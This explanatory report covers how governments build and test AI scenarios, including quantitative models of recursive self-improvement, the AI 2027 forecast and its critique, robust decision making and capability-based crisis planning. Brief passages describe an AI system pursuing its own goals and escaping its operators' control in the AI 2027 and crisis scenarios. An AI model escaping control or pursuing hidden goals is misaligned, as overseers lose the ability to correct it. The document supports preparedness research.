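| 2023 scenario | 2026 scenario | Changes in score |
|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | Slow Burn | Adoption from 2 to 1, access from 1 to 2 |
| AI Wild West | Open Frontier | Capability from 3 to 1 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Transformation Economy | Adoption from 3 to 5 |
| AI on a Knife Edge | Take-Off | Security from 4 to 1, cooperation from 2 to 1 |
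| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Merged into Take-Off | Replaced by Augmented Growth |

Some of these changes show how far the starting point had moved. The team dropped the title "AI Disappoints" because it now thought AI was unlikely to disappoint conclusively, even if the highest capabilities took longer to develop. The new version gives more weight to firms finding uses for the systems they already have. Other changes, such as the one to the adoption score for mass job losses, correct or clarify the first set and would have been worth making even if AI had not advanced.

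GO-Science lowered Open Frontier's capability score from 3 to 1 so that the scenario would represent a slowdown rather than a continuation. Because the scale is relative to the present, the lower score does not mean that the AI systems in the new story are weaker than those in the old one.

The obvious fix is to revise the scenarios on a schedule, at an interval that depends on how fast the technology changes. Over the three years that separated the two British sets, time horizons would grow about 35-fold if they doubled every seven months and about 500-fold if they doubled every four. Annual revision would reduce the growth between revisions to roughly threefold and eightfold. A team could manage more frequent revisions by updating only the three capability trajectories each year and rewriting the full narratives when a change in the trajectories made them misleading.

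Frequent revision can introduce its own continuity bias. The team may raise its expectations in every scenario after a year of fast progress and lower them after a slow one. It would then follow the latest trend and still be unprepared for the next break. Keeping the older scenarios, with a note on what has happened since, would make this easier to notice.

It would also help to keep at least one measure that isn't defined relative to the present, such as the longest software task that an AI system completes 80% of the time. If a licensing law applied to every system with a capability score of 3 or more, and that score were defined relative to the present, the next revision of the scenarios could lower a system's score. The system would then be exempt even though neither it nor the law had changed.

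## How are scenarios checked against quantitative models?

Planners need only a calculator to check a date that depends on a single doubling time, as several dates in the British scenarios do. But most claims in a scenario involve several quantities that affect one another, so planners can put those quantities into a model, run it forward from the present and compare the results with the scenario.

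### What a model can check

A quantitative model can show whether the numbers in a scenario are consistent. Suppose a scenario for 2030 has AI systems doing half of all office work while the electricity supply grows by 10%. A group comparing outcomes two at a time would probably accept this, because more AI and more electricity sound compatible. But a model that calculates how much electricity the data centres need might show that supply would have to grow by 30%.

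A quantitative model can also show whether a scenario leaves enough time to reach its end state. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. If that trend holds, a scenario that needs a hundred times today's capacity in four years is just possible. If capacity only doubled each year, it would reach sixteen times today's level in those four years.

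Finally, planners can change one input at a time to see which ones affect the result most. If slower construction delays the end state by three years and a shortage of researchers delays it by a month, the assumption about construction deserves more scrutiny. (Testing a policy against thousands of combinations of inputs is a separate technique.) A scenario that passes all these checks is possible under the model's assumptions, but not necessarily likely.

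### Story and simulation

Joseph Alcamo, an environmental scientist, described a way of combining the two in a 2001 report for the European Environment Agency. He called it story-and-simulation, and it works as a cycle:

1. A panel of officials, experts and other interested people drafts the stories.
2. A smaller team turns each story into numbers for the main driving forces, such as population growth.
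3. Modellers run those numbers and report the results to the panel.
4. The panel revises the stories where the results contradict them, and the team adjusts the numbers.
5. They repeat this until stories and results agree, then send both to outside reviewers.

Narrative scenarios can include changes in politics and values that no equation represents. Planners check the narratives against quantitative models to rule out outcomes that are numerically inconsistent.

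Climate researchers have made the most use of scenarios combined with quantitative models. For the IPCC's emissions scenarios of 2000, six modelling teams turned four storylines into 40 scenarios. Different models produced quite different emissions from the same storyline, so readers could see how much the results depended on the model. The next generation, the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways, began with five narratives. When modellers added climate targets, none of them found a way to keep warming to about 2°C in the narrative of rivalry between regions. That narrative was coherent but incompatible with the target, at least under the models' assumptions about costs and the speed of change.

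Alcamo recognised that the second step is a weak point. If a story includes the statement "trust in government is high", somebody has to decide how that affects tax revenue or energy use, and another team could reasonably choose different numbers. The models also influence what the panel feels free to write, which accounts for some of the continuity bias in the climate scenarios.

There are quantitative models of AI too, but much less of this back-and-forth between modellers and critics. Sarma and colleagues recommend testing the influential ones as severely as climate or macroeconomic models. Independent institutions would challenge the core assumptions, publish how the results change with the inputs, and compare predictions with outcomes.

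### Three models of advanced AI

In 2023, Tom Davidson of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy published one of the first formal models of an AI takeoff. Its central quantity is effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. The user estimates how much effective compute it would take to train an AI that can do all cognitive tasks, and how much less would be enough for 20% of them, weighted by economic value. The user also sets the returns to research on chips and software. As effective compute grows, AI takes over more tasks, including some of that research, which makes effective compute grow faster. The main output is the time between AI being able to do 20% of tasks and being able to do all of them. Davidson's median estimate was about three years, and the result depends heavily on the gap between the two training requirements.

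Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) adds a model of the economy that funds AI development. It links three modules. In the first, investment in chips, data centres and research produces effective compute. In the second, effective compute determines which tasks AI can automate and how many "digital workers" are available. In the third, automation raises output, part of which is reinvested in AI. Users can change the returns to research, the cost of expanding capacity quickly, how well AI can substitute for people, and how much effective compute full automation needs. The model then projects output, consumption, investment and automation over time.

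*GATE* could test only parts of the British scenarios. In the basic version, a single planner with perfect foresight chooses every investment, which rules out mistaken investments and therefore the market correction in Slow Burn. An optional add-on lets investors be uncertain and learn. The model also assumes that displaced workers either all move smoothly to other tasks or all leave the labour force permanently, whereas in Transformation Economy half of them find new jobs. An analyst could run both extremes and treat the scenario as lying somewhere between them.

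Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, concentrate on wages. They rank the small tasks that make up human work by complexity and assume that the frontier of what machines can do advances at a fixed exponential rate. Automation makes workers less scarce, which pushes wages down. The accumulation of machines and other capital makes workers scarcer again, which pushes wages up. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), which summarises the model without the equations, identifies the distribution of task complexity as the key difference between the four scenarios:

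| Scenario | Assumption about tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Some tasks always remain too complex | Output grows about 2% a year, and wages rise with it |
| Baseline AGI | Machines can do everything within 20 years | Wages rise slightly, then collapse before full automation; output eventually grows 18% a year |
| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do everything within 5 years | Wages collapse after about 3 years |
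| Bout of automation | Machines quickly take over many tasks, but a long tail remains | Wages collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

Wages can therefore collapse while people still have tasks that machines cannot do. The paper gives a formula for long-run wage growth when a fixed proportion of the remaining tasks is automated each year. With its parameter values, wages grow by 2% a year if 1% of those tasks are automated annually, and by 18% a year if 9% are. Beyond 9%, capital can't grow fast enough to keep up with automation. Wage growth falls to 12% when 12% of the tasks are automated each year, and to zero at 18%. Above 18%, wages fall until a worker earns no more than the machine that could replace them. The parameters are only illustrative, so the exact figures mean little. But a minister in that economy would see faster automation bring faster wage growth up to the point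 where further acceleration began to slow it.

Korinek and Suh assume a speed of automation, so their main model shows what would follow if AGI arrived in 5 years or 20, but doesn't predict when it will arrive. Davidson's model and *GATE* are both designed to calculate the speed, which requires modeling how AI speeds up its own development.

### How a smooth loop produces an abrupt change

Cunningham and colleagues start from a standard economic model of research. Let A be the level of algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computing power it takes to train a system of a given ability. Let L be the amount of research labour. Then

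**yearly improvement in A = L^λ × A^(1−β)**

Here λ is the return to research labour, and β is the rate at which new ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

**growth rate of A = L^λ × A^(−β)**

If the number of researchers stays the same and β is positive, growth slows down as A rises. AI companies have avoided this by hiring more people and buying more computers. Now suppose AI systems supply the research labour, in proportion to A. Replacing L with A gives

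**growth rate of A ∝ A^λ × A^(−β) = A^(λ−β)**

Full automation of AI research does not by itself guarantee an explosion. If λ is smaller than β, progress still slows down, even though AI is doing all the research. If they are equal, growth is exponential. If λ is larger, each advance makes the next one come faster.

The table shows what this does to doubling times if the first doubling of A takes a year:

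| λ − β | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 5th | 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 12 months | 17 months | 24 months | 4 years | 23 years |
| 0 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| +0.5 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | 3 months | 16 days |

In the last row, A is 2 times its starting level after one year, about 6 times after two and 68 times after three. Five months later, A becomes infinite. The growth is continuous and the equation's parameters stay constant, but an official who reads one progress report a year would still experience the third year as an abrupt change.

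Real systems do not reach infinity, so the equation must stop being accurate at some point. Assuming that labour is the only input also overstates the strength of the loop, because AI researchers need computers for experiments just as human researchers do.

### How strong is the loop now?

To allow for those other inputs, Cunningham and colleagues break the loop into three measurable parts and multiply them. Progress becomes self-sustaining, meaning that it accelerates without any growth in human labour or computing power, if the product is greater than one:

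- **Return to research.** Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, so the ratio of their growth rates is about 1.
- **Effect of algorithms on capability.** Measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), this is about 6.5. A 10% gain in algorithmic efficiency adds a little over 0.6 points.
- **Effect of capability on research.** This is the least certain part. For the product to exceed one, each extra ECI point has to raise research productivity by at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%.

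They estimate the current figure at 9%. Anthropic staff reported that Claude models made them four times as productive, and the company's best model had gained 16 points since February 2025, when the productivity benefit was not clearly above zero. A fourfold gain spread over 16 points is 9% a point, compounded. At that rate, one extra point of capability leads to research that eventually adds a little over half a point, which in turn leads to about a third of a point, and so on. The loop amplifies progress but fades unless something else also raises capability.

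The researchers think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. If the true gain were twofold, the top of the range METR found in a survey of technical workers, the figure would be only about 4%. But an average over 16 points can understate a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, the current figure would be 17%, which is above the threshold.

The threshold itself is no firmer. It assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but the paper lists estimates from 1.5-fold to 10-fold. Keeping everything else the same, a few of these give the following:

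| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Productivity gain per ECI point needed for self-sustaining progress |
|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 18% |
| 3-fold | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 13% |
| 10-fold | 7% |

With the highest estimate, 9% would already be enough. METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), a note by two of the researchers, calls the calibration "very loose" and says they cannot rule out a substantial acceleration. It seems fair to read this as probably below the threshold and getting closer, but a licensing office shouldn't base its staffing on the 9% figure.

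It shouldn't rely on the visible pace of progress either. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the same threshold as a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for infections, and finds that a system can cross it before any acceleration is visible. Progress can also be rapid for other reasons, such as heavy spending on chips, while the self-improvement loop remains weak.

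An acceleration could also be temporary. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use 50 units of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. A tenfold efficiency gain in that process reduces the total from 100 to 55, but a hundredfold gain reduces it only to 50.5. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, because the loop is briefly strong, then stalls until AI can improve the other process too. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to verify, as in making software run faster, so a spurt of this kind is quite plausible. The capabilities that accelerate may also be narrow, more useful for AI research and mathematics than for the rest of the economy.

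### AI 2027: a story with its own forecasts

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known attempt to develop an AI scenario and its numerical estimates together. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that focuses on AI systems that can speed up AI research. These systems make the company's algorithmic progress 50% faster by early 2026 and three times as fast by January 2027.

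The writers call this number the progress multiplier. A multiplier of 3 means that a week of work with AI achieves as much as three weeks without it, including the time spent waiting for experiments. It applies only to improvements in algorithms, which they say account for about half of AI progress. The rest comes from more computing power, so a multiplier of 3 roughly doubles the overall pace.

The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) reports the milestones that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote on a whiteboard, from a superhuman coder in early 2027 to superintelligence. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) summarises what happens along the way. Chinese spies steal OpenBrain's best model, and later the company's newest system shows signs of pursuing its own goals. The company's leaders must either shut the system down and lose the race to China, or continue and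 risk losing control. The writers produced two endings, one in which development slows and one in which the race continues.

*AI 2027* was written one period at a time, then scrapped and written again the same way. It draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. It aims for predictive accuracy, so it is closer to a forecast in the form of a story than to a scenario in a set. 2027 was the year the team thought most likely for AGI, but their median dates were later. They also thought events in 2027 could plausibly unfold up to about five times faster or slower than in the story.

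The story gives enough figures for readers to check them against each other. In its 2026, AI uses 38 gigawatts of power worldwide, 33 of them in the United States, and China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power. If electricity use is proportional to computing power, China needs about 4.6 gigawatts, which leaves less than half a gigawatt for all other countries. The plot doesn't depend on this, but a model that added up the regions would have revealed the problem.

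The date of the superhuman coder matters much more, and it comes from a separate timelines forecast. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, which a computational physicist published in June 2025 under the name titotal, explains how the forecast works. The simpler of the forecast's two methods starts from a time horizon of 15 minutes at an 80% success rate and estimates when the horizon will be long enough for a superhuman coder. One forecaster, Eli Lifland, set the required horizon at ten years of work, and the other, Nikola Jurkovic, set it at a month and a half.

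Each gave about 40% probability to exponential growth, with a doubling every 4.5 months, and about 40% to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. That second curve has the same mathematical form as the feedback equation, with λ − β equal to about 0.15. A simple calculation from the central values, leaving out any speed-up from AI research, shows how much depends on the choice of curve:

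| | Threshold of 1.5 months | Threshold of 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Every doubling takes 4.5 months | 45 months | 73 months |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time | 29 months | 37 months |

The forecasters' disagreement about the threshold shifts the date at which the exponential curve reaches it by more than two years, compared with eight months for the other curve.

### The dispute over the model

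Each doubling is shorter than the last, and together they never take more than 45 months, so the second curve reaches infinity at that point whatever the starting horizon. As titotal points out, the curve would put the superhuman coder's arrival before the end of 2029 even if the horizon started at a nanosecond. This might be acceptable in a short-range approximation, but the curve would then need good evidence. The forecasters argued, among other things, that going from one-month to two-month tasks takes less new skill than going from one-day to two-day tasks. The critic doubted this for AI systems, which learn from examples, because there are far fewer worked examples of year-long projects than of short ones.

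The historical data could not distinguish between very different forecasts. METR had only 11 data points at the time, and titotal fitted two different accelerating curves to them about equally well. One reached infinity by 2030, while the other reached a horizon of a few months.

Running the model back to 2022 exposed another problem. The forecast added a speed-up from AI-assisted research to every curve, including the one labelled exponential, and this speed-up implied that AI progress had become about 66% faster since 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had made algorithmic progress 3% to 30% faster.

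The forecasters preferred their second, more complicated method, which began by predicting when AI would match the best human on a test of research engineering. The write-up showed a curve fitted to past scores on that test, but the simulation instead used dates the forecasters had entered by hand. Lifland replied that the curve had informed their estimates, and he agreed to make this clear. He also agreed to drop one argument for the accelerating curve and accepted that a widely shared graph did not represent the model's output. An updated version treated the 10% figure as uncertain instead of fixed.

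The forecasters and their critic, titotal, still disagreed about the standard a model should meet. The forecasters thought theirs was imperfect but the least bad one available, and that publishing it let others see and attack the reasoning behind their dates. Titotal thought a model needs strong theoretical support or a good match with past data before anyone acts on its predictions. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, a third party's review, welcomed the criticism but argued that titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with the past.

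Both positions are reasonable for different uses. A rough model can show that the date depends mostly on the shape of the curve. But it isn't reliable enough for a ministry to plan on having until March 2027, and the simulations led many readers to think it was.

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, released a substantially revised model of timelines and takeoff speeds in December 2025. Two months later, its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress on the quantitative measures had been roughly 65% as fast as in the scenario. If that pace held for the whole path, the superhuman coder would arrive around March 2028 instead of March 2027, which is about 23 months after the scenario was published.

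The group deserves credit for grading itself, which few scenario writers do. The writers explain that they based 2025 and 2026 largely on extrapolating trends in a straight line, and that AI's effect on its own development becomes large only after that. A score for 2025 therefore mostly tests the extrapolation and provides little evidence about the later effect, which is the most disputed part of the story. If that effect is as strong as they assumed, the same rapid takeoff could still follow a one-year delay at the start, but if it is weaker, events would fall increasingly behind the story.

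### Causes outside the equations

Changing a model's inputs shows how much each one matters, but it can't show the effect of causes the model leaves out. *GATE*, for instance, omits the supply of good training data and any new kinds of work that appear as old ones disappear, so no combination of settings would show a data shortage slowing progress.

Adding one missing cause can change the whole shape of the result. Most of these models assume that better algorithms help equally at every scale of computing. Cunningham and colleagues cite strong evidence that past improvements have mostly helped the largest training runs, and they illustrate the extreme case with a different equation:

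**capability = the smaller of A and T, multiplied by T**

where T is training compute. If A and T are both 10, capability is 100. Raising A to 1,000 leaves it at 100, because the better algorithms have no extra computing power to exploit. In such a world, automating AI research would achieve little until somebody had built more data centres.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) identifies another neglected factor, the time it takes to go once around the loop. Progress can reach infinity on a fixed date, as in the equation above, only if that time rapidly approaches zero. If every new generation needs even a few weeks of training and testing, growth can still be faster than exponential, but progress stays finite at every date. This matters to officials because a fixed minimum time between generations is also the minimum time they have to inspect each one.

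Comparing several models helps only if their main assumptions differ. Davidson's model and *GATE* both make effective compute the main driver of AI ability. If that assumption is wrong, both models will be wrong, so their agreement is only weak evidence for their results.

Political causes are the hardest to include in a quantitative model. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. A modeller could represent this as slower growth in computing power, but would have to guess how much slower, and the model would not explain why people objected or what would change their minds.

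The timelines model has no variable for the turning points of *AI 2027*, which include a successful theft, a warning that the safety team takes to its leaders, and the leaders' decision that separates the two endings. Planners can find such events by reading a scenario line by line and marking everything that no variable represents. They then have to test these events some other way, for example in a tabletop exercise where people play the companies and governments. An exercise can show that a decision is believable, but not how likely real executives would be to make it.

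## How is a policy tested across many possible futures?

The simplest way to look for weaknesses in a policy is to stress-test it against a finished set of scenarios. Poudyal (2026), in *Stress-testing university AI governance*, notes that this usually happens in a workshop, where participants discuss how the policy would perform in several futures and suggest changes.

Suppose a draft licensing law gives the office six months to decide each application and lets a developer release its system if the office misses the deadline. In Slow Burn, the deadline protects developers from needless delay. In Open Frontier, hundreds of small developers apply at once, and many systems go on sale without inspection. In Take-Off, developers replace their systems so quickly that most of the office's decisions concern obsolete ones.

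A workshop could find these problems in an afternoon. An obvious solution is to ban release until the office has decided, but this would make the outcome worse in Slow Burn and better in Take-Off, and the discussion gives officials no agreed way to weigh the loss against the gain. Poudyal adds that the results of such workshops are hard to reproduce or audit, so another group could study the same law and reach a different conclusion.

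### Comparing policies by regret

One way to make the comparison explicit is to score several policies in each future. Suppose the officials are choosing between three:

- **Light rules** require developers to register their systems and report accidents.
- **Strict licensing** requires a full inspection before every release.
- **Staged rules** start light and tighten as AI systems reach set levels of capability (choosing those levels is a problem of its own).

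The officials score each policy from 0 to 100, counting both the benefits of AI and the harm avoided. They then work out its regret in each future, which is the number of points by which it falls short of the best policy there. With invented scores, the results might look like this, with regret in brackets:

| | Slow progress | Continued progress | Take-off | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
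| Light rules | 90 (0) | 60 (10) | 0 (70) | 70 |
| Strict licensing | 50 (40) | 60 (10) | 70 (0) | 40 |
| Staged rules | 75 (15) | 70 (0) | 50 (20) | 20 |

Staged rules are the best policy in only one of the three futures, but they are never more than 20 points behind the best. The officials should choose them if they want to minimise their maximum regret, a criterion that the statistician L. J. Savage described around 1950.

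They would choose differently if they had probabilities they trusted, though whether such probabilities are possible is disputed. With a 60% chance of slow progress, 30% of continued progress and 10% of take-off, light rules have an expected score of 72, staged rules 71 and strict licensing 55. Light rules come first because they do so well in the most likely future, although they score zero in a take-off. Moving just two percentage points from slow progress to take-off would put staged rules ahead.

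Now suppose the analysis omitted a fourth future, in which capability jumps overnight before the office can tighten the staged rules. In this future, light rules score 0, strict licensing 60 and staged rules 10. Staged rules are 50 points behind strict licensing, so their maximum regret rises from 20 to 50. Strict licensing still has a maximum regret of 40, so adding this future makes it the preferred policy, even though none of the original scores has changed.

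### Robust decision making

Robust decision making reduces this danger by testing policies in hundreds or even millions of cases. Lempert and colleagues demonstrated the method at RAND in 2003. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) contrasts it with the more common practice of using models and data to describe a single best-estimate future.

An analysis starts with four lists. For the licensing office, they might include:

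- **Levers**, the actions officials could take now: which systems need a licence, how many inspectors to hire, and whether to allow interim tests.
- **Uncertainties**, which officials do not control: how fast capability grows, how many developers apply, and how long it takes to train an inspector.
- **Relationships**, which connect the other lists: how the backlog depends on applications and staff, for example, or how the risk of an accident depends on the backlog.
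- **Measures**, the standards for judging results: accidents, delays to useful systems, and public spending.

Analysts put the relationships into a computer model, which calculates a policy's result for any combination of uncertain values. They run a candidate policy through many combinations and search for those where its regret is high. They then revise the policy to deal with the failures and search again. If they find no serious failure, the case for the policy becomes stronger, but only for the futures that the model can produce.

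A policy is robust in this sense if its regret is small across a wide range of futures and by several measures. This is looser than Savage's rule, because a robust policy may still have high regret in a few futures. Analysts can also use relative regret, which divides regret by the best score available. A shortfall of $100 matters more if the best policy would have earned $200 than if it would have earned $1 million.

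Lempert and colleagues want the model to produce as many different plausible futures as possible rather than to forecast. They would rather include some impossible futures than leave out one that matters, because analysts can later discard a case that proves impossible but can't examine one the model never produced.

### A test on the twenty-first century

Lempert and colleagues tried the method on a deliberately hard question: what governments should do now to keep economic growth over the next century from ruining the environment. Their modified version of the Wonderland model divided the world into a rich North and a poorer South. The most important uncertainties were how fast the economy would grow and how fast pollution per unit of output would fall, which they called the decoupling rate.

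The team began with 16 fixed policies, which raised the decoupling rate by 0, 1, 2 or 4 percentage points in each half of the world. To map one policy's regret, they used a computer to compare all 16 policies in 121 combinations of growth and decoupling, holding everything else constant. This produced 1,936 results for one map, and they made more maps for other uncertainties and measures.

The team placed three futures on the same chart, based on the Global Scenario Group's Conventional Worlds, Barbarization and Great Transitions families. These tell very different stories, but the first two had the same underlying growth rate, 1.8% a year, and their decoupling rates differed by only half a percentage point. All three sat close together, leaving most of the chart empty. A policy that worked in all three could still have failed across much of the range the team considered plausible.

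One policy, Slight Speed-Up, raised decoupling by one percentage point everywhere. It looked robust on a measure of human development in the North, with only mild regret in almost every future mapped. On a measure that covered the whole world and gave weight to the environment, its regret was "overwhelming" wherever the economy grew faster than decoupling could offset. The team applied that label to any relative regret above 2%, a cutoff they chose. A much more aggressive policy, Crash Effort, did well in those futures but had considerable regret where the problem would largely have gone away without it.

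Each of the 16 fixed policies failed badly on at least one measure over a wide range of futures. The team therefore tried policies that set environmental milestones and adjusted to meet them. These were more robust, but a further search found futures in which they also failed. The next version, Safety Valve, set ten-year milestones and adjusted policy every year to reach them, unless the cost became too high. It performed well on all four measures over a wide range of futures.

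The computer still found a few futures where Safety Valve did badly. Instead of revising the policy again, the team asked how likely those futures would have to be for another policy to be the better choice. Ministers still have to judge whether those futures are that likely, but this is a narrower question than what will happen this century.

Finally, a group of RAND experts standing in for the people affected suggested surprises that would break with current trends. The team added them to the model and tested the policies again. This step matters for technology because a surprise can change the model's equations as well as its inputs.

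The study is good evidence that a search can expose weaknesses that a few scenarios would miss. It is much weaker evidence for Safety Valve, because the model was simple and no real governments or citizens took part. Lempert and colleagues acknowledge this and make no policy recommendations.

### Finding the conditions for failure

A search can produce thousands of failures, too many for officials to read. Scenario discovery summarises them by looking for the conditions that most of them share. Bryant (2009), in *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms*, explains that this is done so that decision-makers know which conditions could lead to unacceptable results and can add a hedge against them.

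Scenario discovery reverses the usual order of work. Analysts start with a policy, look for futures in which it would fail, and then write a scenario about those futures. The British scenario team wrote its scenarios first and left officials to test policies against them.

Suppose the officials run their licensing policy 1,000 times with different inputs, and it fails in 200 of the runs. They find that failures are concentrated where AI capability doubles in less than four months and an inspector takes more than nine months to train. This region contains 180 runs, of which 150 are failures. Two figures describe how good a summary it is:

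- **Coverage** is the share of all failures that the region contains. Here it is 150 ÷ 200, or 75%.
- **Density** is the share of runs in the region that are failures. Here it is 150 ÷ 180, or 83%.

The region of fast progress and slow training accounts for most of the failures, but 50 happen outside it and need another explanation. The policy also works in 30 runs inside the region, so these conditions do not guarantee failure. Still, the failure rate inside the region (its density) is 83%, far above the 20% in the whole set.

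Widening the region usually raises coverage and lowers density. If the officials relaxed both conditions and the new region had 300 runs with 180 failures, coverage would rise to 90% and density would fall to 60%. The region would include more of the failures, but also 120 successful runs.

Analysts often find these regions with the patient rule induction method (PRIM). It starts with all the runs and repeatedly removes a thin slice from one end of one input's range, such as the tenth of runs with the slowest progress. Each time, it removes the slice that most increases the share of failures among the remaining runs. This produces a series of smaller regions, and the analysts choose one that balances coverage, density and simplicity.

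EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python* shows how sharp the compromise can be. It reworks data from a renewable energy study by Bryant and Lempert, with 882 runs and 89 cases of interest. One region that PRIM found had a density of 100% (every run in it was a case of interest), but its coverage was only 51%, so it missed 44 of the 89. The region also depended on limits to six inputs, which would be hard to turn into a scenario that a minister could remember.

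PRIM can also find patterns that are due to chance, especially when it has many inputs to choose from. *A generalized many objective optimization approach for scenario discovery* (2018) lists this among several weaknesses. Another is that a series of individually sensible cuts may miss a better region that required a different start. Proposed remedies include running the search with different subsets of the inputs and dropping any region that includes a condition with no statistically significant effect.

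In the licensing example, the obvious response is to train inspectors before they are needed. The officials would then run all the cases again with the revised policy, because the change could create a new problem. If progress is slow, for instance, the trained inspectors may leave for better jobs, and the policy could fail in futures where it had previously worked.

Density describes the runs that analysts chose to make, so a density of 83% does not mean that the policy has an 83% chance of failing if those conditions arise. Analysts often sample the inputs evenly because they do not know how likely each value is, and a different way of sampling the same futures would produce a different figure.

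### Testing a government's capabilities

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing what a government can do across many written scenarios, a method borrowed from defence planning and emergency management. It relies on written scenarios because nobody has a credible simulation of an AI system escaping its operators' control while several ministries disagree about who is in charge.

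Britain's experience with COVID-19 illustrates the danger of preparing for one expected crisis. An influenza pandemic topped the British risk register, a list of the most serious threats to the country, from 2008 to 2020. The preparations for influenza did not anticipate spread by people without symptoms, which was a defining feature of COVID-19.

The researchers start with four kinds of AI crisis: loss of control, concentration of power, biological attack and cyberattack. For each, they choose three yes-or-no distinctions, which give eight combinations. For cyberattack, the distinctions are whether someone intends the harm, whether access to the AI capability is concentrated or widespread, and whether the system acts without human approval. They look for a published scenario to fit each combination and prefer the most severe if several fit. Four groups of eight would make 32 scenarios, but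 the paper gives the total as 28 in one place and 29 in another.

They then list 65 capabilities, each a combination of an action and its target. One example is containing a deployed AI system by cutting it off. For every capability in every scenario, raters answer three yes-or-no questions, which the paper calls gates:

1. Does the scenario create a need for this capability?
2. Could a competent government put it to use in time without special preparation?
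3. Would the response fail without it?

They also rate its effectiveness and the harm it could cause to others, each on a three-point scale. Keeping these ratings separate prevents a strong result on one from hiding a failure on another. For example, shutting down a country's data centres might stop a dangerous system but also close hospitals, and an average score would make the policy seem moderately good.

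A government can then rank the capabilities by whichever rule suits its aims. It might count the scenarios in which a capability helps without doing severe harm, or only those in which it changes the course of the crisis. The paper calls the first rule "no-regret", which is a looser use of the term because the rule does not compare a capability with the best alternative. A capability could pass even if another would have worked much better.

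The pilot covered only 13 of the 65 capabilities, and no more than two people rated each one. Mengesha and colleagues hold the results lightly, but some are useful as hypotheses:

- All but one of the 13 capabilities generally needed preparation in advance.
- The gap between needing a capability and being able to improvise it was largest for loss of control, at 62% of the cases examined, and smallest for cyberattacks, at 36%.
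- Some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 capabilities at once.
- Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the rules.

The researchers suggest that a government could use a finding like the last one to start preparing before it has settled its priorities. That may be right, but some of the agreement among the five rules arises because the researchers wrote four of them to count any capability that is at least partly effective. Under the fifth, which requires a decisive effect, mobilising institutions qualified in only 4% of scenarios, while containing deployed systems qualified in 32%, the highest share. A government that wants to coordinate a response would therefore start with different capabilities from one that wants to stop a crisis outright.

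The choice of scenarios also affects any ranking based on counts, and can give one kind of emergency more weight without anyone explicitly assigning it. The United States once built a national list of emergency capabilities from 15 scenarios, 12 of which involved terrorism. A capability that helped only against terrorism could score 80%, while one that was essential in the other three scenarios but didn't help against terrorism could score no more than 20%.

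Mengesha and colleagues choose their distinctions in advance to make this bias easier to see, but they accept that it remains. Every scenario in their library fits at least two of the five British scenarios for 2030, but the library fits Take-Off much better than Slow Burn, whose compatibility score was only 14%. A government that used the library without noticing this would prepare mostly for rapid progress.

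The method identifies the capabilities governments need, but officials would still have to check whether their own ministries have each one and decide when to use it. They could start cheaply by naming a lead institution for each kind of crisis and making sure its staff know whom to call at AI companies and allied regulators.

### Finding where the rules run out

A government can have capable staff and still respond badly if nobody knows who has the authority to decide. Poudyal looked for this weakness in the public rules of five Western Australian universities, using 133 documents collected by July 2026.

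Poudyal tested the rules against related futures by choosing five kinds of activity and making the AI system more autonomous in each. At the lowest level, AI assists a person. At the next, it carries out a task that the person has set and will review. At the highest, it acts with little human review. For example, an AI system might help a student during a lecture, attend one in the student's place, or represent the student in an appeal. Three levels in five activities, applied to five universities, gave 75 cases.

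Poudyal then asked whether the documents provided a complete route to an accountable decision. The rules had to cover the situation, name someone with authority to decide and the criteria for deciding, set out a usable procedure, and protect the important rights at stake. If they failed on any one of these points, the whole route counted as a failure. Averaging the results would have been misleading, since excellent privacy rules do not help a student who can't find anyone authorised to decide.

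The number of cases with a complete route fell sharply as AI became more autonomous:

| What the AI does | Cases with a complete route |
|---|---|
| Assists a person | 16 of 25 |
| Carries out a delegated task | 4 of 25 |
| Acts with little human review | 0 of 25 |

Poudyal uses "breakpoint" to mean the level at which a route first breaks, and this level varied by activity. Four of the five universities could still handle an assessed assignment that a student had delegated to AI, because their academic integrity rules already covered it. All five had a route for an AI system that remembered a student's work within one course, where responsibility was clear, but none had one for a profile that followed the student across courses, where it was unclear who was responsible.

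Missing authority was the most common failure, with 50 cases. In each case somebody was nominally responsible, such as a lecturer or a committee, but the documents gave too little guidance on how to decide. Naming another office would therefore not have helped much.

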